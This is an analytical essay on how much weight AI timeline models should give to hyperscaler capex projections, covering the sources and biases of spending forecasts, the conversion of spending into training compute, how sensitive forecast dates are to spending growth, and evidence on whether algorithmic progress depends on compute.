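# How Much Weight AI Timeline Models Should Give to Industry Spending Projections

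## What spending projections are and where timeline models use them

An AI timeline model is a quantitative model that gives dates, or probabilities of dates, for artificial intelligence reaching a stated ability. Many such models use forecasts of computing power, because AI systems have improved as developers trained them with more of it. With some further assumptions, a forecast of computing power becomes a forecast of ability. Much of the money spent on computing power passes through the hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle). A model builder therefore often needs a figure for their future capital expenditure, or capex, which is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. Companies, brokers, banks and consultants all publish such figures, but it is unclear how far to trust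 them.

A forecaster in late 2026 who needs a figure for AI spending in 2030 could use the consensus estimate, which is the average or median of brokerage analysts' published forecasts. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts it at $777 billion for 2026 and about $1.1 trillion for 2027. It then changes little, reaching about $1.2 trillion in 2030. The forecaster could instead extend the recent trend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, reports in *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* that the capex of the five companies above has grown 70% a year since OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023. Four more years at that pace, starting from $777 billion, would give about $6.5 trillion in 2030.

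The two candidates differ more than fivefold. The larger one, $6.5 trillion, sounds absurd and may be. UBS's *Robust fundamentals justify higher AI capex* equates $1.3 trillion of AI capex with around 1% of world GDP, which would put $6.5 trillion near 5%. But the smaller one makes a strong claim too, because it requires the boom to nearly stop after 2027.

### Who issues the projections

The best-informed projections are company guidance, a company's public statement of what it expects to spend in the current or next financial year. Executives, who know which orders they have signed, give it to shareholders alongside quarterly results. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) records that Alphabet alone reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments in October 2026. However, guidance gives little detail beyond the current year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together guided to $720–740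 billion for 2026, but for 2027 they offered only phrases such as "increase significantly" and "meaningfully more". Even current-year guidance can be wrong if deliveries are late. Microsoft cut its 2026 figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late with capacity.

Executives also have reasons to bias their guidance, and the direction depends on stock market sentiment. American Century's *From the Cloud to Chips* (2026) describes how shares rose on news of huge capex plans until investors began to worry about the cost in late 2025. Meta's shares fell in 2026 after it added $10–20 billion to its plans. Oracle then gave guidance unusually far ahead. 罗 (2026), in *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期，云收入同比增长103%*, reports that Oracle told investors in October 2026 to expect lower capex in its 2029 financial year, along with far better cash flow, and that its shares rose more than 13% at one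 point. Companies may now gain by sounding restrained, so a forecaster can't assume that guidance is biased in the same direction every year.

Consensus estimates look further ahead than company guidance. Analysts at brokerages build a spreadsheet model of each company, and data vendors combine the models for fund managers. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses one such collection, Visible Alpha, to project that the five hyperscalers will spend a further $5.3 trillion on capex by 2030. But much of the analysts' new information comes from the companies' latest guidance. Goldman Sachs reported that third-quarter results in 2025 pushed the consensus for 2026 up to $527 billion, and Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, an investor's account of the same earnings season, described analysts as "playing catch-up". Analysts also risk less embarrassment by staying close to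 the consensus than by departing from it and being wrong.

For years that no company has given guidance on, analysts can do little more than judge what each company can afford. Vanguard's series is flat from 2027 to 2030, which may reflect the lack of a view more than a deliberate forecast of a plateau. It also may not match what investors privately believe. According to 赵, in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*, Goldman Sachs considered its own above-consensus 2027 forecast closer to what fund managers actually expected.

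Market-research firms sell forecasts to the companies that make equipment and the companies that buy it. Gartner, one of the largest, bases each forecast on a model of a particular market segment, informed by interviews, client enquiries and relationships with 12,000 enterprises, including both suppliers and buyers. Its standard forecasts look five years ahead. Clients use them to check their internal forecasts and validate business plans. This can become circular, because suppliers' expectations feed into the forecasts that suppliers then use to support those expectations. Suppliers presumably prefer forecasts of a large market, though a firm that also sells to buyers has some reason not to inflate its forecasts.

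These firms' forecasts differ considerably. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a TrendForce forecast that capex at nine American and Chinese companies will grow 60% in 2027. Fibre Systems reports that Dell'Oro expects worldwide data-centre capex to rise from nearly $1 trillion in 2026 to $1.7 trillion in 2030, or about 14% a year. Definitions explain part of the gap, since a company's capex includes more than data centres, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

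Banks and consultancies publish the largest totals, for clients and often for the public. Fortune (2026) cites McKinsey's estimate of $6.7 trillion of data-centre investment by 2030, and Ruberry (2026), in *Global AI infrastructure spending could top $31T, PwC estimates*, reports a projection that runs to 2050. The method behind such a total matters more than the total itself. Lee and Greenbaum (2026), in *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs study, start from Wall Street's estimates of data-centre revenue at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. They assume that Nvidia takes 75% of all spending on computing hardware, then add the buildings and power plants that the chips would need. This gives $765 billion in 2026, $1.6 trillion in 2031 and about $7.6 trillion in all. Lee and Greenbaum call this a scenario, not a forecast, but people who copy the total into a model tend to leave out that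 caution.

A different team at Goldman Sachs asked what would happen if AI investment reached 2–3% of GDP, as railway and car building once did, and got about $1.1 trillion for 2027, compared with a consensus of $920 billion at the time (龙, *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*). Banks also have a commercial interest here, because they arrange the borrowing. JPMorgan expects debt to fund about $4.1 trillion of the $5.5 trillion it projects (TechNews, *小摩上調預測，2030 年全球 AI 基建支出估達 5.5 兆美元*, 2026).

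Suppliers issue projections too, and reports can differ on what those projections mean. Barchart reported Nvidia's $3–4 trillion projection as total data-centre spending by 2030, while The Motley Fool's *Jensen Huang's $4 Trillion Artificial Intelligence (AI) Projection* treats $4 trillion as the amount the world might spend each year by then. A forecaster who picks the wrong reading will be off by a factor of several, even if Nvidia's projection is accurate.

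The remaining projections are the plans of AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the models and rent or commission much of the hardware. A lab knows its research ambitions better than any analyst does, but its ability to pay depends on investors who have yet to commit. *AI Capex 2026* (Patience, 2026) noted that the labs' combined revenues were a fraction of what others were investing on their behalf. Lab plans typically cover several years and are written partly for investors, chip suppliers and power companies. Announcing a large plan can help a lab secure the money and capacity the plan assumes, so the plan is a bid for resources as well as a forecast. When a hyperscaler builds a data centre and a lab rents it, adding the lab's plan to the hyperscaler's capex counts the data centre twice.

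Totals also cover different companies. Fitzgerald counts four, S&P Global five and American Century seven. The credit-rating arm of S&P Global counts six, including SpaceX, according to Gibson (2026) in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*. Some companies include finance leases (long rentals that work much like purchases) in their capex and some don't.

The more serious problem is that the projections depend on one another. Analysts follow company guidance, and Lee and Greenbaum's total follows the analysts. Several long-range totals between $4 trillion and $8 trillion are therefore much weaker evidence than as many independent estimates would be.

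### From dollars to training compute

A timeline model rarely uses dollars directly. What it usually needs is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The conversion is a product of five terms:

> training compute = spending × share spent on AI chips × price-performance × share of the chips given to one training run × time in use

The share spent on AI chips is below one because capex also pays for land, buildings, power equipment and, at Amazon, warehouses. Price-performance is the number of computing operations per second that a dollar of hardware provides. The share given to one run is small because companies also use their chips for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gives a figure of about 2.5% of installed capacity for a leading model. Time in use is the length of the run minus the time the chips are idle.

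This example converts spending into training compute, using round numbers chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. Suppose companies spend $1 trillion and half of it buys AI chips. If each dollar of chips performs 20 billion operations a second, the chips together perform 10^22 operations a second. If one training run uses 2% of that capacity for five million seconds, about two months, it performs 10^27 operations.

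The formula oversimplifies timing. Capex is a yearly flow, but a training run draws on the stock of working chips, including those bought in earlier years. If spending grows 70% a year, the latest year accounts for only about 41% of all spending so far. Capacity is also switched on some time after it is paid for, and Lee and Greenbaum describe this gap as widening. A careful modeler therefore adds up several years of purchases, subtracts retired chips and allows for the delay.

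Hyperscaler capex is a reasonable starting point because, by Epoch AI's count, the five companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It is an incomplete guide, though, because another Epoch AI analysis concluded that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models and the work of developing them. Training compute can also grow much faster than spending if developers concentrate more chips on a single run. *AI in 2030* reports that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, well above the 1.7-fold growth in capex.

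Many models also use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. If researchers in 2030 can get the same result with a tenth of the operations they needed in 2026, a run of 10^27 operations in 2030 counts as 10^28 in 2026 terms. Spending affects algorithmic progress less directly than it affects training compute. Epoch AI cites some evidence that researchers need growing amounts of computing power to find better algorithms, in which case a spending shortfall would slow growth in both. If they don't, algorithmic progress could continue even if spending slumped.

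### Measuring a forecast's error

Because the terms multiply, it is convenient to measure a projection's error by its log error, the natural logarithm of actual spending divided by forecast spending. A positive log error means the forecast was too low. For a forecast of 100 and an outcome of 150, the log error is ln(1.5), or about +0.41. Swapping the two numbers changes it to −0.41, whereas the percentage error goes from +50% to −33%, even though both forecasts miss by the same factor. Log errors along the chain also add up, so an error of +0.41 on spending and one of −0.41 on price-performance cancel exactly. On this scale, the gap between the consensus and the trend for 2030 is about 1.7.

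The pattern of forecast errors over time matters as much as their size. Systematic optimism means that forecasts exceed outcomes on average across many cases and periods, so log errors are mostly negative in good years and bad. Steady caution means that forecasts fall short of outcomes on average, so log errors are mostly positive. Regime-blindness means that forecasters assume the present pattern will hold and so miss breaks in either direction. Their errors change sign when the market turns, and they revise their forecasts late.

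Suppose spending runs 100, 150, 225 and then 180, and a forecaster predicts 20% growth every year. The forecasts are 120, 180 and 270, so spending is 25% above the forecast twice and a third below it once. The log errors are +0.22, +0.22 and −0.41, which average about 0.01. An average over a whole cycle can therefore make a forecaster who misses both the boom and the downturn look accurate and unbiased. An average over the boom years alone would make the same forecaster look cautious.

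S&P Global divides capex cycles into four phases (build, stretch, overshoot and digest), with lower investment in the last. In the present boom, analysts who raise their estimates after each round of company results could be consistently too cautious, or they could be failing to account for changes of phase and have seen only the upswing so far. Data from the upswing can't distinguish these explanations, which call for conflicting corrections. If analysts are consistently too cautious, every projection should be scaled up by a constant factor. But if they are missing changes of phase, that correction would help only until the market turned, and would then make the worst error larger.

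### Copying, extrapolating or deriving

A timeline model can treat spending in three ways. The simplest is to copy a published projection. The projection draws on information that outsiders lack, especially about the next year or so, but it also reflects the issuer's incentives, choice of companies and definition of capex.

Another method is to extrapolate a trend. *AI in 2030* defends this as the baseline, assuming that recent growth continues unless there is an obvious reason why it can't. The method doesn't depend on anyone's sales pitch, but it doesn't account for changes in the conditions behind the trend, and there may already be an obvious reason why growth can't continue. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers' operating cash flow was growing about 23% a year and their capex about 70%, so capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. After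 that, the companies would have to borrow, issue shares or run down their cash to stay on trend. Epoch AI adds that its trend lines are not "all-things-considered forecasts".

The last option is to derive investment inside the model, based on how much investors would spend given what AI can earn. *AI in 2030* cites a simplified macroeconomic model by Erdil and colleagues (2025) in which a large enough training run can automate all work, and the optimal level of AI investment rapidly climbs to double-digit percentages of world GDP. This kind of model can produce a break from past spending patterns, which a copied consensus or a fitted trend line will not do except by luck. However, the spending path then depends on assumptions about how much ability a given amount of compute produces and what that ability is worth, which are close to what a timeline model is meant to estimate. The model also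 describes what investors ought to do if they accept its premise. By UBS's measure, hyperscaler capex in 2026 is still well under 1% of world GDP, so either investors doubt the premise or something besides expected returns is holding them back.

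## How far an error in spending moves a forecast date

Effective compute has been growing so quickly that even a large error in the level of spending is worth only a few months of growth. Suppose effective compute stands at X today and grows by a factor G each year. It then reaches a threshold X* after T years, where

> T = ln(X*/X) / ln G

Now suppose spending turns out lower than the forecast by a factor k and stays lower by that factor, while still growing at the rate the forecaster expected. If training compute shrinks by the same factor and nothing else changes, effective compute is k times smaller at every date. It reaches the threshold late by

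> delay = ln k / ln G

years. The distance to the threshold has dropped out, so the delay is the same for an ability two years away as for one twenty years away.

If training compute grows 3.6× a year and algorithms improve 3.0× a year, both rates that timeline modelers have used, effective compute grows 3.6 × 3.0 = 10.8× a year. Halving the level of spending then delays the forecast date by ln 2 / ln 10.8 = 0.69 / 2.38 = 0.29 years, or about 3.5 months. Cutting it tenfold delays the date by roughly a year. By this arithmetic, the fivefold gap between the consensus and the trend for 2030 moves the date by about eight months.

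### When the growth rate falls

That last figure is too reassuring, because the gap between consensus and trend keeps widening. It comes from a difference in growth rates: the consensus has capex growing about 11% a year to 2030, against 70% on the trend. A lasting difference of this kind needs another formula. Write c for the logarithm of training compute's yearly growth factor and a for the logarithm of the algorithmic one. If they fall to c′ and a′, a threshold that was T years away is now further off:

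> new wait = T × (c + a) / (c′ + a′)

The delay now grows with T, so distant thresholds slip by more years than near ones.

A threshold five years away at the original rates requires effective compute to rise about 150,000-fold. If spending stops growing, compute still grows as hardware gets cheaper, here by an illustrative 1.4× a year. If algorithms keep improving 3.0× a year, effective compute grows 4.2× a year and reaches the threshold in about 8 years. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, to about 1.3× a year, reaching the threshold takes about 19 years.

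| Case | Compute growth per year | Algorithmic growth per year | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 3.6× | 3.0× | 5.0 |
| Spending halves once, then grows as before | 3.6× | 3.0× | 5.3 |
| Capex follows the consensus, algorithms unaffected | 2.4× | 3.0× | 6.1 |
| Capex follows the consensus, algorithms slow in proportion | 2.4× | 2.1× | 7.5 |
| Spending stops growing, algorithms unaffected | 1.4× | 3.0× | 8.3 |
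| Spending stops growing, algorithms slow in proportion | 1.4× | 1.3× | 19.0 |

The two consensus rows assume that growth in training compute slows by as much as growth in capex, and that the slower growth continues past 2030. Under those assumptions, using the consensus instead of the trend moves the date by 1 to 2.5 years.

The effect of a slowdown depends on when it starts as well as how deep it is. If spending grows on trend for three more years and then goes flat, only the progress expected in the last two years of a five-year wait takes longer. The total wait becomes 6.3 years if algorithmic progress is unaffected and 10.6 years if it slows in proportion. A threshold less than three years away wouldn't move at all, and because of the lag between paying for chips and using them, one somewhat further away probably wouldn't either. A forecaster interested in 2028 can therefore mostly ignore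 spending projections for 2030, but a forecast for 2035 depends heavily on growth rates in years for which no company gives guidance.

Overestimating the growth rate also shifts the date more than underestimating it by the same amount. Suppose the logarithmic growth rate of compute is 50% higher or lower than expected, so that compute grows 6.8× or 1.9× a year instead of 3.6×. If algorithmic progress is unaffected, the five-year threshold arrives 1.1 years early in the fast case and 1.8 years late in the slow one. If algorithmic progress speeds up or slows down along with compute, the threshold arrives 1.7 years early or 5 years late. A forecaster who is equally unsure in both directions about spending growth should therefore have a distribution of dates with a long tail on the late side.

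Whether algorithmic progress depends on compute makes the largest difference in the table, and it matters more than how fast algorithms improve. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a historical rate of about 3× a year, with anything from 2× to 6× consistent with the data. If spending stops growing and algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute, the wait is 9.6 years at 2× and 7.2 years at 6×. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, the wait is 19 years at any rate in that range, because the algorithmic rate cancels and the formula reduces to T × c/c′. A one-off shortfall also causes a longer delay if algorithms depend on compute. Permanently halving all compute would eventually put both compute and algorithms ln 2 / ln 3.6 years behind their original path, a delay of about 6.5 months instead of 3.5.

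### A model in which everything slows together

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes the most explicit argument for the proportional case. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that the 50% time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute grew exponentially. The paper forecasts how the time horizon will change if compute growth slows.

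Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C times an algorithmic multiplier A:

> Y = F(A × C)

They leave the shape of F open at this stage. The second equation describes how algorithms improve, and it comes from a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

> dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help. The positive exponent β represents ideas becoming harder to find as the easy ones run out. Researchers don't appear in the equation because Whitfill and colleagues assume that the bottleneck is compute rather than labour, partly because this is plausible and partly, as they acknowledge, because it keeps the mathematics simple.

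Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This ratio is constant only if E^λ and A^β grow at the same rate, so in the long run algorithms grow at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that reaching this steady state takes months, because the inputs have been growing so fast.

Now let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises 1%. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a lab's research compute, the two equations combine into one:

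> growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

The 1 in the bracket is the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β is the indirect effect through better algorithms. Time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too, which requires F to be a power law. If γ stays constant, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute's growth rate would lengthen the doubling time from seven months to fourteen.

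Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant, using two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share nearly the same algorithms and differ mainly in training compute, so if γ is constant, plotting the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of compute should give a straight line. They estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks and measured the Llama ones directly, though less carefully than METR normally does. A single slope fitted to all 30 data points gave a shared-slope R² of 0.906, where 1 would mean that every line was straight and had the same slope. The lines levelled off somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which uses the extra compute inefficiently. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949. The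 fitted slope was about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8.

This is decent evidence about F over four orders of magnitude of compute, but not about the second equation. The test is clean because it holds algorithms fixed within a family, which also means it can't show what drives algorithmic progress. The second equation rests on assumption and on two exponential trends that ran side by side for six years, as many other trends in AI did. In the worked example, that equation accounts for most of the difference between a wait of 8 years and one of 19.

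Whitfill and colleagues needed a compute forecast to get dates, so they built one from OpenAI's past and projected spending. They reconstructed the company's research spending since 2018 from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then added its internal projections to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They converted dollars into operations by assuming that price-performance keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Compute on this path grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then slows. They assume it keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030.

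With the slowdown in compute growth, an AI that completes one-month tasks at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, the date the simple trend gives. At 80% reliability, the one-month milestone comes seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones slip further because, as in the worked example, more of the wait falls after the slowdown begins. Compute stays near its trend until about 2028, so the slowdown seems to lengthen the remaining wait for the 50% milestone from a year or two to about five years.

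Whitfill and colleagues also tested how much the result depends on their simplifications. When they add human researchers to the second equation, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. When they let γ decline as compute rises, as it might given the levelling-off, the delays get longer, and the one-week milestone slips by seven years instead of two. Their framework also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress of about 3.5× a year. This is close to the usual figure, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2× to 37×, so the agreement means little.

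The dates deserve less weight than the method because they rest on a leaked plan from one lab, OpenAI, which may not follow it. Every arrival date after 2030 also depends on the growth rate in the plan's final year, the year OpenAI can have known least about. The paper forecasts delays even though the plan is very ambitious, and only because exponential growth is hard to sustain even with enormous spending.

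Recent evidence also weakens the assumption of constant growth. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40% acceleration in METR's time-horizon trend to October 2024, and a 90% acceleration in Epoch AI's index of capabilities to April 2024. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four metrics showed strong evidence of a speed-up, which the analysis attributes to reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. Growth in the time horizon could still be proportional to growth in compute if compute growth had sped up by as much at the same time. But if a new training method caused the speed-up, the time horizon's growth rate can change for reasons that have little to do with how fast spending grows.

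Finally, Whitfill and colleagues' model excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems become good enough at AI research that progress accelerates without extra hardware. They say the model applies only until such a process begins. If it began in 2029, spending in the 2030s would hardly affect later milestones, and only errors in projected spending before 2029 would matter.

### Anthropic's evidence that software dominates

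Some of the best evidence that hardware matters less than outsiders thought came from Anthropic in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded to an OpenAI proposal that labs limit their models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

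Bengio and colleagues judged in early 2026 that the largest training runs had probably already passed 10^26 operations. So Anthropic matched or beat rival models in 2026 while using less training compute than some developers had used earlier. Such a run also needs only 0.2% of the chips that $1 trillion of industry spending provides, on the round numbers used earlier to convert dollars into compute.

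The statement covers most, but not all, of the year's models. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more. But backslashN cites a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, so the number isn't low because that stage was left out.

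Kaplan's data also show that capabilities can improve a lot while pretraining loss barely changes. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them and scored only 137. The gains came largely from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the index scores came from differing evaluation set-ups, but a 22-point rise with no real change in loss is hard to attribute to those differences. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so these gains still required hardware, but a forecaster who tracks only the size of pretraining runs will miss a lot of progress.

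Spending projections matter to a timeline forecast. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic's budget is consistent with that. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown about 3× a year. If the final training runs of most Claude models are small, most of Anthropic's compute spending must go to experiments and serving customers.

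Kaplan's two claims are consistent, because algorithms can supply most of the growth in effective compute and still depend on compute for their discovery. In the proportional case, the algorithmic rate cancelled out of the formula, so a larger contribution from algorithms didn't make the date less sensitive to spending. A larger contribution reduces the effect of spending errors only to the extent that labs could have found the same algorithms with fewer chips.

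The AI Futures Project's timeline model contains the same tension. In most of the simulations behind *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), software accounts for most of the progress toward human-level AI. Yet the modelers expect that compute growth may slow as chip production, investment and energy reach their limits. They also expect that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back even a lab that had automated its coding. In some of their runs, an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid self-improvement by AI systems, stalls and resumes only when more compute becomes available.

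### Whether better algorithms need more compute

A spending slowdown lets researchers run fewer experiments. It could also reduce what they gain from the improvements they find, because some algorithms help only in large training runs.

There is strong evidence that scale affected algorithmic progress over the past decade. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) re-examines an earlier estimate that language-model algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and traces 91% of the efficiency gains to two innovations whose benefit grows with scale. If training runs had stayed small, most of the measured progress wouldn't have appeared.

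*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Patel and Han trained small models, using up to 10^19 operations, on combinations of the public training recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12.0 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9× a year, well below the usual estimate of 3×. The shortfall could be due to the models' small scale, the lack of access to the labs' private methods, or the use of fairly easy tests.

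How much this matters for a future slowdown depends on how labs measure progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A lab trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the lab reports a gain of about 3.3×. If the lab had run its new algorithms with only 10^25 operations, the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a gain of 2.5×. The difference between the two gains comes from scaling up and would vanish if compute stopped growing. Davidson considers it small because labs probably compare models every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time.

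In the worked example, Davidson's correction removes about a quarter of logarithmic algorithmic growth. With compute growing at 1.4× a year, this raises the wait from about 8 years to about 10, far short of the proportional model's 19. Scale dependence alone could justify the proportional model only if a new innovation were as scale-dependent as the two big historical ones and a slowdown kept labs from running it at the scale where it helps.

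The dependence on experiments is harder to estimate, and the best evidence comes from inside one company. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on the choice of benchmarks, and falls to 1.4× when the analysis includes other labs' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

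If METR is right, progress can speed up without a matching rise in training compute, which counts against strict proportionality. But training compute isn't the same as research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Counting that increase brings AI's own share of the speed-up below 50%. Tadepalli uses a simple formula in which software progress is proportional to

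> labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

where labour includes work by AI systems. In this formula, halving research compute slows software progress by 27% if labour stays the same. To make up for it, human and AI researchers together would have to supply 76% more labour. AI systems might well supply that much within a year or two, so the formula leaves room for software to progress through a spending slump. It doesn't make the slump harmless, since the same labour would have achieved more with the missing chips.

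A separate estimate suggests a delay of similar size. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that labs move compute away from capabilities research. They roughly estimate that capping this research at 15% of a lab's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their illustrative breakdown, capabilities research takes 64% of a lab's compute before the cap, so the cut would be about fourfold. For a cut of that size, the rule for a one-off shortfall gives a delay of 1.1 years if algorithms depend fully on compute and 0.6 years if they don't depend on it at all. The agreement with the higher figure may be luck, since Larsen and Dean use a different model and a different milestone.

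MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. If algorithms improved at that rate independently of compute, flat spending would stretch a five-year wait only to between 6 and 6.5 years. But catch-up progress is about reaching a level that someone else may already have reached, and followers can learn from the leader's published methods and outputs. Timeline models are usually about the leader, which has nobody to copy, so these rates don't settle whether software matters more than spending.

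The right assumption seems to lie between the two extremes in the table. Full proportionality leaves out AI labour, which seems to be speeding up research already. Full independence would mean that labs are buying enormous amounts of research compute for little benefit. A timeline model can let a fraction of algorithmic growth scale with compute growth while the rest continues as before. If the fraction is one half, flat spending stretches the five-year wait to about 11.5 years. A forecaster who expects AI to take over most research labour soon should choose a smaller fraction, and one who thinks experiments will remain the bottleneck should choose a larger one. Moving the fraction from zero to one adds nearly eleven years to the wait, while halving the level of spending adds a few months.

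## Forecasts of data-centre spending since 2023 against the money spent

Analysts have underestimated the capex of the big technology companies in every year of the AI boom. In 2024 and 2025 the companies spent 35% and 38% more than the consensus at the start of the year implied, and in 2026 they are heading for about 31% more. By the formula for a one-off shortfall, each of these errors would shift a timeline forecast by less than two months. But three consecutive underestimates amount to a wrong growth rate. A forecaster who took 20% a year from the consensus and applied it from 2023 onwards would have expected $268 billion in 2026. The true figure will be about $730 billion, a log error of 1.0.

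### What the companies spent

Fitzgerald puts the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at $155 billion in 2023, $251 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. Growth was 62% in 2024 and 66% in 2025. These are company-wide totals that include finance leases. Vanguard's figures for the same years are nearly the same, at $154 billion, $241 billion and $416 billion, but it doesn't name the companies it covers.

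Other counts differ more. Goldman Sachs used $398 billion for 2025, while Bloomberg's total for the same four companies was $359 billion, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). The highest and lowest counts are 0.15 apart on the log scale, about half a typical forecasting error in this boom. Comparing one firm's forecast with another firm's count of actual spending can therefore create an apparent error or hide a real one. Comparing growth rates avoids most of this problem because each firm uses the same definition for both years, so differences in definition largely cancel.

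Most of 2026's spending has already happened. Fitzgerald reports that the four companies spent over $515 billion in the first nine months, including over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their October guidance of $720–740 billion for the year leaves $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter. The midpoint, $730 billion, would be 75% more than in 2025. If Vanguard's figure of $777 billion for 2026 covered the same four companies, they would have to spend about $262 billion in the fourth quarter, so it probably includes another company, perhaps Oracle.

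The final total could still be above or below the guidance. To reach the bottom of their ranges, Alphabet has to spend at least $63 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $51 billion in the third, and Meta at least $49 billion, up from $35 billion. Amazon tends to spend more than its guidance. In October 2024 it guided to $75 billion for the year and then spent $84 billion. A year later it guided to $125 billion, according to TrendForce's *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025), and spent $135 billion. But a four-company total of $700 billion or $760 billion would change the log errors for 2026 by only 0.04.

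### Forecasts of each year's growth

At the start of both 2024 and 2025, consensus estimates implied that hyperscaler capex would grow by roughly 20% that year. Growth exceeded 50% both times, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). The market-research firm Dell'Oro's forecast for 2024 was also too low, at 17% growth in hyperscale cloud capex (Converge Digest, 2024).

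Analysts raised their expectations for 2026, but not by enough. *The $600 billion wave of AI ‘capex’ growth boosting stocks* (Edwards, 2026) collects the forecasts that Wall Street firms held in late January 2026. Goldman Sachs and Bank of America both expected capex to grow 36%, and Wells Fargo put the consensus at 34%. Wells Fargo also pointed out that capex over the previous 12 months had beaten the year-earlier consensus by 50 percentage points. TrendForce raised its growth forecast from 24% in October 2025 (*CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026*, 2025) to 40% in November and 61% by February 2026 (*Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026*, 2026).

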